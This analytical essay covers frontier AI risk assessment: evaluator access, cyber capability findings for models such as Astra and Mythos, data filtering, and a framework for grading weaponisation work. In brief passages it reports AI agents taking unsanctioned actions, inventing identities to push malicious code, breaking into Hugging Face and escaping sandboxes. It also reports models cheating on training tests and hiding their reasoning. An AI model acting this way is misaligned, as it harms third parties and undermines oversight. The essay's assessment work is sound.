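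*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers played this role with the larger model, using OpenAI's own training methods. They made one version that no longer refused, then trained versions specifically for biology and for hacking. They never released any of them.

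The researchers easily cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model could still do everything else about as well as before. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it now answered questions it had previously refused and partly because it had improved at biology. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had added training data to address this weakness.

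The hacking version's score on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises rose only slightly, by less than the margin of error. In the simulated networks, neither it nor any other model tested completed an exercise without hints. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with security.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises at least once. A well-funded group searching published code in private might accept that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't. The same model is therefore more capable when the group uses it than when the intruder does.

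Overall, the altered models performed below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its High threshold in both areas. The biology version performed roughly as well as o3 in a set of outside tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High even after this training, and OpenAI released it.

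The study is better evidence than an ordinary release test because the researchers specified which attacker they were imitating and made a serious attempt to do so. Its result is still a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their scaffolds were basic and that an attacker might gain by restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. A state could also spend more than the attacker they imitated. Attackers can also wait for better tools, applying the scaffolds of 2027 to weights released in 2025.

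The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that, on most biology tests, at least one of them already matched or nearly matched it. They hadn't given the other models the same extra training, so if anything the comparison overstates how much gpt-oss added. They warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually cross a dangerous threshold without any single release appearing to matter.

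### What outside evaluators can see

OpenAI could run this study because it had everything it needed in-house. Outside evaluators usually get much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. A shortage of any of these can make an evaluator miss a dangerous capability.

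With black-box access, an evaluator can put questions to the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. This can include access to a version without refusals. Nobody can try every possible input, so the result depends heavily on which methods the evaluator chooses. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internal workings and train it further. It may include the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, which helps with rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who samples it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but could estimate its likelihood directly from the next-word probabilities. White-box access gives the evaluator access to everything, including the signals that pass through the network as it works. Researchers have used it on open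 models to find abilities that questioning had missed.

It helps an outside evaluator to know about the model's training data, how the company deploys the model, the company's own test results and its safeguards. Training data suggests what the model may have learned, and so what to test for. The company's standing instructions to the model can show whether it failed to answer because it couldn't or because it was told not to. Full records of the company's own tests would let the evaluator see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. In practice, evaluators may get far less. OpenAI once gave METR, an independent evaluator, only an assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results.

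The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of them AISI, had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually find only the obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Without rerunning a failed test, an evaluator may never learn that the software was at fault.

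Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three packages. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They think companies could already offer AL2 safely. They argue that deeper access or fuller information can partly make up for a short evaluation, but that access, information and time generally don't seem able to replace one another. For instance, a hidden trigger planted in a model is very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has read all the training data.

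The packages are based on published research and discussions with experts, and nobody has measured how many dangers evaluators miss under each. The case for white-box access is based on work with open models, since no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed one. Deeper access also creates a security risk, because thieves could target an evaluator who has an unrestricted model and the means to train it. Charnock and colleagues would reduce this risk by keeping the weights on the developer's servers.

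Access was still a problem in September 2026. When AISI examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, it had little time and couldn't finish testing the model as an agent. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing.

### How much a pass proves

An example with invented numbers shows why missed dangers matter so much. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is over a dangerous threshold. The model then passes a test that misses 20% of models over the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

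Imagine 1,000 such models. Of these, 200 are over the threshold, and the test misses 40 of them. The other 800 are under it, and 720 of them pass. So 760 models pass, and 40 of those are dangerous. As a formula:

P(over | pass) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5.3%.

Passing the test has reduced the chance from 20% to about 5.3%, which is a meaningful drop but still well above zero. Whether 5.3% is low enough depends on how harmful it would be to be wrong in each direction, which the test can't measure.

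Weak elicitation raises the miss rate. If the test missed half of the dangerous models, the chance that a model that passed is dangerous would be 0.10/0.82, or about 12%. If better access cut the misses to 10%, that chance would be 0.02/0.74, or about 2.7%. Passing a second test with the original error rates would lower it to about 1.2%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Two evaluators who use the same poor scaffold will probably miss the same models, so the second test adds very little.

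A model that the test flags has about a 67% chance (0.16/0.24) of being over the threshold. One flag would therefore be a good reason for precautions and further testing, but a weak basis for announcing that the model had passed the threshold.

### The Astra finding

OpenAI's judgments about Astra went through these stages in less than a month. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI cited preliminary evidence that the model might meet the threshold.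 On 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra met the threshold.

"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "meets". A company could honestly make it at a probability of 10%, if it thought the harm serious enough. Having both meant OpenAI could start taking precautions before it had finished testing.

The strongest evidence for the September judgment came from the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised these for safety but were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. The model received a goal, the source code, common tools and web access, and it could run up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it broke out of the browser's sandbox, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.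 The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

Automated tests gave similar evidence. OpenAI built 22 challenges around software similar to what it uses in its own systems. All but one of the flaws involved were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on ten of the challenges, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on one.

Results from Irregular, an outside security company, are mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which suggests that it meets the part of OpenAI's threshold requiring success against many systems. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This is evidence against Astra meeting the requirement that the systems be hardened.

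The difference may come from elicitation, since Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet. The teams may also have meant different things by "hardened", which outsiders can't check because OpenAI has withheld the products' names. A success is generally better evidence than a failure, so the attack on the official browser release should probably count for more than Irregular's negative results. OpenAI's conclusion seems reasonable on this evidence.

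### Capability that nobody sought

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced Mythos Preview as a general-purpose language model that was strikingly good at computer security. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to have these skills. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that the company attributed them to broader improvements in reasoning about code and in working autonomously. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

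If this is right, a dangerous capability can appear without anyone intending it. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5 had similar cyber results, which offers some independent support because we would expect this if general progress were producing the skill at more than one company. The gpt-oss study also supports this explanation. One company says it got the capability without trying, but Wallace and colleagues, at another company, deliberately tried to produce a model with dangerous hacking skills and got almost nowhere because the model's general weaknesses held it back.

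However, Anthropic's statement is narrower than it may sound, because a company can expect or even welcome a skill that it didn't explicitly train. AI companies train their models heavily on code, and it was well known that a better programmer might also be a better hacker. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for how it trained the model. To check, they would need the detailed account of the training data that Charnock and colleagues include in AL3.

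A developer that knows about a capability can try to reduce it. ITPro reported that Anthropic had experimented with selectively reducing cyber skills while training a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. That model was less advanced at hacking than Mythos, but it is unclear from the report how much of the difference came from these efforts.

A developer also cannot be sure that leaving out the relevant data will remove a capability. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way, to stop refusing requests, and then compared them. They expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology, but it did about as well.

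## Weaponisation-type work

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran banned certain activities without requiring proof of Iran's intent. *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017) describes the relevant part as restrictions on research and other work that could result in a nuclear explosive device. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, quotes that part's first article, which prohibits "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". Iran would have been in breach even if an Iranian physicist had built such a model out of curiosity.

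An assessor of AI developers can use the same kind of test. Work belongs to this level if its product brings a general capability closer to a specified harmful use. The assessor considers what a team has made and how much work remains before somebody could use it for harm, not why the team made it.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) defines AI weaponisation differently, as either the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm or gain an advantage in conflict, or the system's "objective immediate capability" to do so. Gupta and Reddie include capability because intent is hard to prove and is not a sufficient basis for prevention. Under their definition, a system that can produce exploits for unknown flaws is a weaponised capability whatever its developer says, so GPT-6 Astra would have qualified as soon as OpenAI finished training it. That may suit export controls, one of their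 main concerns, because a foreign buyer can misuse a capability that the seller never meant for harm. But an assessor using this definition could not distinguish a company that had only trained a strong general model from one that had also spent a year building an attack tool around it.

Gupta and Reddie also usefully require the harm to be immediate or achievable with "low-resource modifications", which excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to identify military targets. That retraining would be weaponisation-type work, and the resources it requires indicate how far the model is from harmful use.

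### Research, evaluation and deployment

General capability research makes a model better at many things. A company that trains its model on more code makes it better at both repairing and attacking software, without directing it towards either. Such research may add more danger than any attack tool would, but the assessor should record that danger under technical capability.

Evaluation is harder to separate from weaponisation-type work because evaluators often have to make the dangerous thing they want to measure. Wallace and colleagues did weaponisation-type work when they trained gpt-oss for biology and hacking, although they wanted only to estimate the risk and never released the resulting models. Looking at what remains after an evaluation helps to draw the distinction. An evaluation that leaves only scores has produced a finding about capability, whereas one that leaves a specially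 trained model or a collection of working exploits has produced something that somebody could later use for another purpose.

Deployment gives people access to a model. A company that releases a general model with its usual safeguards has not adapted it to any particular harm, even if some customers later do.

### Five activities that defenders also carry out

AI has no agreed list of weaponisation activities like the one in the nuclear deal or the twelve areas that the IAEA's inspectors used. One way to draw up a list is to consider how a general model might fall short of a usable weapon. If the model lacks specialist knowledge, a team can train it on hazardous data. If it refuses, the team can remove the refusals. The team can also build software around the model for one harmful task, connect it to equipment or to a target, and test the whole system under realistic conditions. All five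 activities have legitimate versions.

Gupta and Reddie's military example of hazardous data is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The purpose of chemistry data is harder to infer. Drug developers need to know which compounds are poisonous so they can avoid them, but Gupta and Reddie cite research in which a drug-discovery system, once repurposed, could generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds.

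Evaluators often remove refusals and connect models to networks, which can be dangerous even when the purpose is legitimate. For one set of cyber tests, AISI switched off the companies' filters and gave the models internet access. Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* reports that the models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them with reduced refusals.

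Security companies build attack tools to test their clients' defences, and they want realistic trials as much as attackers do. Dragos, an industrial security company, put an AI model on a mock power-plant network and told it almost nothing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Dragos's account of the trial. The model identified the machines that belonged to the industrial equipment, then found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the settings of the plant's protective relays. The result could help a power company repair its systems, but it would be just as useful to someone planning a blackout.

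Armed forces do some of this work openly. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military is deploying small AI models at scale on modest hardware. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) mentions two commercial systems, Donovan and AIP, that were being tested for battlefield assessment and planning. Calling something weaponisation-type work does not imply wrongdoing. A model that identifies targets for a weapon is clearly a product of such work, even if the army using it obeys the laws of war. Battlefield planning is a less certain case, because the same system might plan an evacuation.

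### OpenAI's models for vetted defenders

During 2026 OpenAI moved from removing refusals to specialist training. In May it gave some defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that this version was trained mainly to be more permissive and was not intended to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In one published example, a user asked for a test of a known exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5 declined, even with the looser filters that OpenAI gives to verified defenders, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool and checked it against a local practice system. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that by June OpenAI was describing an updated version as both "more permissive and more capable".

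GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes training the model to get better at finding unknown flaws and linking exploits together, and to refuse less often. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack techniques. It completed 2.0% after OpenAI removed the filters around it, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. Getting it to comply took more training, which an assessor with access to company records could look for.

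In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that it rates Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and it also proposed repairs. Firefox's makers have released fixes for many of the flaws.

All of these models are products of weaponisation-type work, because OpenAI took a general model and made it more ready to attack software. They are also useful to defenders, although the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that such systems may help attackers too. OpenAI lowers the chance of misuse by checking customers' identities, monitoring their use and requiring them to attest that their work is authorised, but these safeguards don't change the models themselves.

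### Four markers that need no knowledge of motive

Since defenders and attackers do the same things, an assessor needs to describe more about a project than its activity. Four markers could help: how specific the work is to a harm, how far the team has integrated it into a usable system, whether its scale exceeds its stated purpose, and whether the developer declared it. This proposal is based on the nuclear precedent and research into dual-use technology, and nobody has yet tested it on AI developers.

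A product is more specific the fewer other uses it has. Hickey uses the term "distinguishability" for how easily other states can tell civilian from military uses of a technology. He finds it low for the data and algorithms that go into a general model, but notes that it varies a good deal between stages of development. A dataset of labelled naval radars indicates its future use much more clearly than a model that writes good code does.

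Hickey's idea of convertibility costs, the costs of turning a civilian capability into a military one, is useful for assessing integration. They include research on the particular application, combining the model with hardware, testing it, and making it work with existing defence systems. An assessor can estimate how much of this work a team has already done. The longer the rest would take, the easier it is for outsiders to tell the civilian version from the military one.

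To judge scale, the assessor has to know what the stated purpose would require. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a different account, from TechCrunch, in which the project scanned for 948 potential issues and prepared patches for them. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and helps maintainers decide what to repair first, so a large number of exploits is consistent with defence if repairs follow. A company that kept 948 exploits and repaired nothing would have gone well beyond a defensive purpose.

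Declaration is the easiest marker to misread. According to FDD's *Detecting and Halting an Iranian Weaponization Effort* (2025), Iran dispersed its weapons work after mid-2003. It planned to move activities that might leave radioactive traces to secure military sites, and those with a plausible civilian justification to research institutes. Any one of the institute projects might have looked harmless, so an assessor should consider related projects together. Secrecy can also be justified, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. A developer should get credit for declaring work to someone who can check it, such as a regulator or the owner of the system under attack, even if the public learns of it only later.

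Checking for these markers requires access to a developer's projects. FDD, a think tank critical of the Iran nuclear deal, complains that the deal banned weaponisation activities without an explicit mechanism for verifying that Iran had stopped them. A list of AI activities would have the same weakness without such access.

### A red team, a product and a covert project

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. OpenAI did this to its own systems with agents running GPT-6 Cyber and other models. In controlled tests, the agents combined several flaws to escape isolated virtual machines and run code on the computers hosting them. OpenAI then patched software, tightened its network restrictions and reported problems to the makers of the affected products.

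GPT-6 Cyber can also serve as the example of a defensive product. The example of a covert project is hypothetical. A developer says it is building a maintenance assistant for water companies. Meanwhile, an unlisted team trains a copy of the model, with refusals removed, on the control systems of one foreign city, connects it to a replica of the city's pumping network and rehearses a shutdown hundreds of times.

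| Marker | OpenAI's red team | GPT-6 Cyber as a product | Invented covert project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | High: break-ins to particular systems | Medium: attacks on software in general | High: one city's water supply |
| Integration | High: complete attacks that worked in tests | Medium: customers choose the target and set up the work | High: a rehearsed attack on a replica |
| Scale against stated purpose | Consistent: OpenAI attacked its own systems | Uncertain: depends on whether repairs keep pace with exploits | Excessive: maintenance needs no rehearsed shutdowns |
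| Declaration | Declared, with reports to software makers | Declared, with a published risk rating | Concealed |

All three are weaponisation-type work. The red team and the covert project look the same on specificity and integration, which show how close the work is to a usable attack. They differ on scale and declaration, which show whether the developer's account matches what it did. Adding the markers into a single score would hide such differences. For example, an army's openly declared targeting system could get the same total as a half-finished secret one.

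The product is the hardest of the three to judge, partly because customers build on it for their own purposes. A security company might use GPT-6 Cyber to test a client's network, while a dishonest employee there might use it on somebody else's. OpenAI's declaration covers neither project, so an assessor would have to apply the markers again to what each customer built.

### Whether AI needs a separate weaponisation step

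The covert team had a lot of work to do. It would have had less if it had started with GPT-6 Cyber, and future general models may leave even less. The main objection to a separate level for weaponisation-type work is based on this.

Premise 1: General training gives AI models dangerous skills without specialist work.

Premise 2: Very little further work is then necessary before someone can misuse them.

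Premise 3: An assessor cannot usefully detect or classify so little work.

Conclusion: For AI, this level is nearly empty.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a stronger version of the argument. It describes civilian and military AI research as "completely inseparable" because both use the same technologies and differ only in the setting where people deploy them. By contrast, enrichment levels allow some separation between civilian and military nuclear technology.

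Premise 1 has strong support in cybersecurity. Claude Mythos Preview acquired its hacking skills through general training, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber had specialist training and stayed below the Critical threshold, while Astra, a general model, crossed it a few weeks later. Despite its specialist training, GPT-5.6-Cyber also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard version of ExploitBench and at finding and reporting flaws, the latter apparently because its reports were sometimes too short.

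Specialist training still raises scores on ExploitGym. VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* reports 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95% for GPT-5.5, so the specialist model's score was about 52% higher. For the newer pair, The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 42.4% for Astra, a difference of about 14% in relative terms. Perhaps specialist training matters less as general models improve, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI also rebuilt the test between the two comparisons, and some of each difference may come from refusals instead of skill.

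How much work remains under Premise 2 depends on who is doing it. A developer that already has an unrestricted copy of a strong model may need only to choose a target. Cheng and colleagues explain that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those into a complete attack. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reduced the models' refusals and set a test, and the models carried out the attack without anyone building a tool for it.

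An ordinary customer is much further from this kind of work. GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5% completion rate suggests that its refusals are a real obstacle to advanced attacks, at least when someone asks directly. The gpt-oss study showed that people can remove refusals from open-weight models, and The Vanguard USA cites security researchers' complaint that attackers already use such models while defenders face access limits. These attackers may be limited mostly by the model's skill, because the model they can modify may not be the best one available.

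In biology, Premise 2 is much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that general models can give detailed instructions for obtaining and constructing pathogens, simplify technical procedures and help with laboratory errors, including through video and audio. Researchers have bypassed safeguards by claiming to be doing legitimate research. But a person with good instructions still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, as even the experts in the bacteriophage project described earlier did.

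Much weaponisation-type work would take place outside the AI company. An assessor who examined only the developer might miss a customer who was ordering DNA and setting up a laboratory. For biological weapons, DNA orders may be better evidence of such work than anything in the AI company's files. CSIS wants the American government to extend its framework for screening these orders to cover public and private laboratories. The government published the framework in 2023, and a revision due in August 2025 was still unfinished when CSIS wrote.

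The objection also applies poorly to narrow military models. A team building a model to recognise destroyers has to collect and label pictures of destroyers, so most of the dangerous capability comes from specialist work. This also weakens the claim that civilian and military work are completely inseparable. The two kinds of team may share algorithms and chips, but a dataset of naval radars is easy to tell apart from a dataset of crops.

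Premise 3 is partly right. If a developer can adapt a model in an afternoon, an annual inspection will probably miss the work. But brief work can leave detailed records. According to Digital Trends, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent that attacked it. Those records came from the victim and became useful only after the break-in. A developer's own logs could reveal the work earlier, if the developer kept them and let someone else read them.

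The objection therefore holds for a developer with a leading cyber model, but not for AI in general. Finding no weaponisation-type work at such a company offers little reassurance, because the company could finish the remaining work very quickly. The same finding about a biological threat would mean more, as long as the assessor had also looked at the laboratories and their suppliers.

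## Retained option

The third level, a retained option, applies when a developer keeps open a short path to a specified harmful use but does not take it. For example, a developer with a leading cyber model can have no attack project and still be only a few days away from an attack.

A retained option falls between a capability and a decision to act. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, so a company can acquire a dangerous capability more or less by accident. But if the company then stores a version of the model without safeguards, it has kept the option of using that capability, whatever its reasons. Once somebody has chosen a target and started adapting the model to it, the assessor should also record weaponisation-type work.

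The assessor has to specify the harm, because the same company may be a week away from being able to break into a bank and years away from being able to make a pathogen. The assessor also has to specify whose path to that harm is being described, because a company can block all its customers from using a model and still use it itself.

### What keeps a path short

A stored version of the model without safeguards probably does the most to shorten a developer's path to using a dangerous capability. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse requests, so any company that uses this method will have such a version. It may delete the version, lock it away or leave it running. Wallace and colleagues never released their hacking and biology versions of gpt-oss, but a company can withhold a model for years without deleting it.

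A team that has collected hazardous data for an evaluation has also done much of the preparation for training a harmful model. The company can delete the data afterwards, but its specialists will still know how they collected it.

Reserved computing power probably matters less for adapting a model than for using it at scale. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a browser ran for more than a day. Running hundreds of such attacks at once would require many chips, and a company that had to rent them would lose time and might alert the supplier.

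A contract can give a customer its own option to use a model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the US Defense Department had cut its use of Anthropic's Claude. Critics said the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens, while OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. An assessor would need to read the contract to determine which uses it allows, because a customer that already has the right to use a model for some purpose does not have to ask the developer again.

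Finally, a path may be short because only the developer's own promise blocks it. The delay this adds is at most the time the developer needs to change the promise.

### Time to use

Time to use is the AI counterpart of breakout time. It is the estimated time between deciding to use a model for a specified harm and being able to do so.

Consider two invented developers, A and B. An outside evaluator who brings specialist biological data can train both developers' models to the same score, so the finding on technical capability is identical. Developer A stores an unrestricted version that has already had this training. It would need 2 days for internal approval and 5 days to build tools around the model:

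2 + 5 = 7 days.

Developer B filtered hazardous data out of its training set and has no unrestricted version. It would need 60 days to collect the data, 30 to train the model and 5 to build the tools:

60 + 30 + 5 = 95 days.

B also needs approval, but it can get this while it collects data, so approval adds no time. The example leaves out the later laboratory work, which would take both developers equally long.

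Adding up the steps assumes that each must wait for the one before. If B's engineers built the tools during training, the total would be 90 days. Time to use is therefore the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. For B, most of that chain is data collection. If B received the data on the first day, its total would fall to about 35 days.

A longer path gives outsiders more warning. Suppose an inspector visits both companies every 30 days. B's preparations would last through at least three visits. A's would coincide with a visit only if A made its decision in the week before one. If the timing is random, the probability of that is 7/30, or about 23%. If A knew the schedule, it could fit its preparations between visits.

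### Filtering hazardous data before training

B's path is longer partly because B filtered its training data, removing hazardous documents before training so that the model never learned from them. The main alternative is unlearning, which tries to suppress the hazardous knowledge after training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. But they point out that 10,000 steps isn't very much, since anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably continue for a few thousand more. They expected good data to be harder to get, since it would cost perhaps tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of experts' time.

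Later work supports this. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one training run of the kind in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50. They studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained some on all the protein data and others on the same data without viral proteins. Filtering worked well at first. From the smallest size to the largest, predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale in the unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 in the filtered ones. Predictions for non-viral proteins improved by about 0.23 in both.

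The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even in the most expensive case, they restored the lost performance in 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a standard AI chip, for less than $80. This excludes the cost of finding the data, though most protein data is public. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, which is not the same as an ability to cause harm.

Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring their largest model took about three to six times as much computation as restoring one roughly a fifth of its size. The amount of data needed, relative to the original training, also rose with size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found the opposite trend in language models, using medical text. Neither team tested a model with more than 3 billion parameters. Leading models are far larger, and nobody knows how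 much computation and data it would take to restore them.

Developers may be able to do better than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring this model level with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The twentyfold difference is large, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the amount used in the model's original training.

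All of these studies assume an attacker who obtains the weights and then has to find the data. But a developer that filters its training set has to identify the hazardous documents, and unless it deletes them, it keeps a sorted collection of the data it would need to reverse the filtering. Developer B would then need almost none of its 60 days of data collection. Filtering may therefore delay a thief much more than it delays the developer. An assessor should ask what happened to the removed documents and how easily the company could collect them again.

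Filtering is also difficult to do well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the dataset's quality, and notes that whether data is harmful depends on its context. In cybersecurity, a model seems to learn hacking largely from learning to program, so to prevent this a developer would have to remove much of what makes the model useful.

Some newer methods separate dangerous knowledge within the model instead of leaving it out. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained one model on general text and four separable subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, so that a developer could offer different abilities to different users without training a new model for each group. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes steering hazardous knowledge into particular components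 and removing them from the public version, while the company keeps the complete model for authorised users. This could protect the public better than refusals do, because a thief who took the public version would not get the missing components. However, it does not make the hazardous knowledge any harder for the company itself to use.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, share the same underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests, block exploit-writing, penetration testing and most biology research. An older Claude model answers blocked requests instead. Organisations that do such work can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

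Customers outside the programmes would have to pass Anthropic's checks, deceive the company or defeat the classifiers. Anthropic would need far fewer steps because it already runs the less restricted version every day. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also gives test results for Claude Opus 5.5 "without safeguards", so the company has run at least one other model this way. No outsider has published an estimate of Anthropic's time to use, but for a cyberattack it could hardly be longer than a few days.

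When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June, it argued that the same requests can be beneficial from a security professional or a biologist and dangerous from a malicious user. It also reported that Mythos 5 had helped its own scientists do parts of drug design about ten times faster. If Anthropic had released only one version, strict safeguards would have denied these benefits to legitimate users, and omitting them would have helped attackers. These reasons fully explain why the less restricted version exists, so an assessor can record a retained option without suspecting a worse motive.

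For a time, US export controls kept customers from using Mythos 5. A set of American organisations regained access after the government approved it. Controls like these make it harder for customers to use a model, but the developer still has the weights on its servers.

Anthropic also limited one kind of capability during training. Help Net Security reports that the company kept some of the new model's skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models, at about the level of Opus 5.5. A limit like this should last longer than a filter on requests, because nobody can switch it off. However, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, notes that the evaluator METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. If Anthropic still has that version, the limit applies to its customers more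 than to the company.

### Models held back from release

Customers have no authorised access to a model that the developer keeps for itself. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises a November 2026 Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees at the two companies doubted that their strongest models were fit for public release, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Some wanted to stop training new models. They worried that models were learning to cheat on the tests used to train them and were increasingly hiding their reasoning.

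The companies gave safety as their reason for caution. OpenAI said its new requirements could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Anthropic as saying it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic had also delayed training a recent model to strengthen its security.

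A company may also have more routine reasons for not releasing a model. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic said it trains many exploratory versions as a standard part of research and does not intend to release them.

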